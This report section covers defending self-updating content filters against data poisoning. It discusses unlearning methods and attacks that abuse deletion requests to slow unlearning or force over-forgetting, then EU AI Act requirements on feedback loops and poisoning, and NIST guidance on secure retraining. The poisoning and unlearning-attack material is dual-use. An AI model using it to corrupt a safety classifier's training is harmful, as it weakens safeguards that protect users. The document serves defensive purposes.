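*MUBox* (2025) reports tests of several unlearning methods on image classifiers. The tests assumed that the owner had already identified the poison, and success still varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting. One method, PGU, preserved the model's accuracy when it had to forget 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when it had to forget 5,000.

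Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data designed to make unlearning slow and computationally intensive, then ask for its deletion. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) surveys further attacks, including requests that make a model forget more than it should. A company that trains a filter on users' messages may receive deletion requests under privacy law, so it could face such attacks even if it never uses unlearning to remove poison.

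If a filter is quick to train, retraining it on cleaned data is easier to check than unlearning, because the operator knows exactly what the new version learned from. Unlearning is more attractive when retraining costs too much or some of the poison remains unidentified. A filter produced by unlearning still needs the same tests as any other new version.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems that keep learning after release to prevent outputs that may be biased from affecting later inputs, or to limit that risk as much as they can. A filter that trains on its own wrong decisions closely fits this description of what the Act calls a feedback loop. Where appropriate, developers of high-risk systems must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as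 ways to make a system robust, but it does not require a person to approve each update.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most high-risk systems on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Whether weekly retraining counts as such a change could determine whether an existing self-updating system is covered.

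Article 15 probably does not apply to the filter on a general-purpose chatbot. A filter that blocks instructions for making weapons could count as a safety component, which the amended Act defines as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. But a safety component is generally high-risk only if it also belongs to a regulated product or a listed use, and a general-purpose chatbot is neither. A filter inside a hiring system or a medical device could be covered as part of that system.

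Since 2 December 2026, a different part of the Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Union lists prompt guardrails and content filtering as possible safeguards, and expects providers to correct misuse they observe or others report. A company that relies on such a filter therefore has a legal reason not to leave a known bypass open for long while it reviews an update.

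*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's security rules, both in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

### NIST guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to write more specific advice. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, by NIST staff members Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), lists secure retraining and data provenance among the needs of AI security and notes that existing guidelines are often "very high-level".

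In a discussion draft for predictive AI, NIST (2026) adapts its general security controls to systems that learn from new data, and several apply directly to an update loop. Organisations would analyse the effect of changes to the data pipeline, because even minor changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour. They would not deploy a model that misses their quality targets. They would keep a baseline record of data, pipeline and model settings, which would help with rollback, and restrict each automated account to the datasets it needs. NIST also warns that an organisation could put its own system out of service through "uncontrolled iterations updating the training model".

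The draft's two examples are a system that predicts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants, so applying the draft to safety classifiers takes some interpretation. It lists provenance, control over configuration changes and fail-safe procedures as possible additions but does not yet explain how to apply them. It does not specify how many examples a person should review or how long to hold data back.

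NIST had planned to publish a fuller version for public comment by mid-2026. On 20 October, following an executive order on terminology, it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The January outline was still the latest draft it listed for predictive systems.
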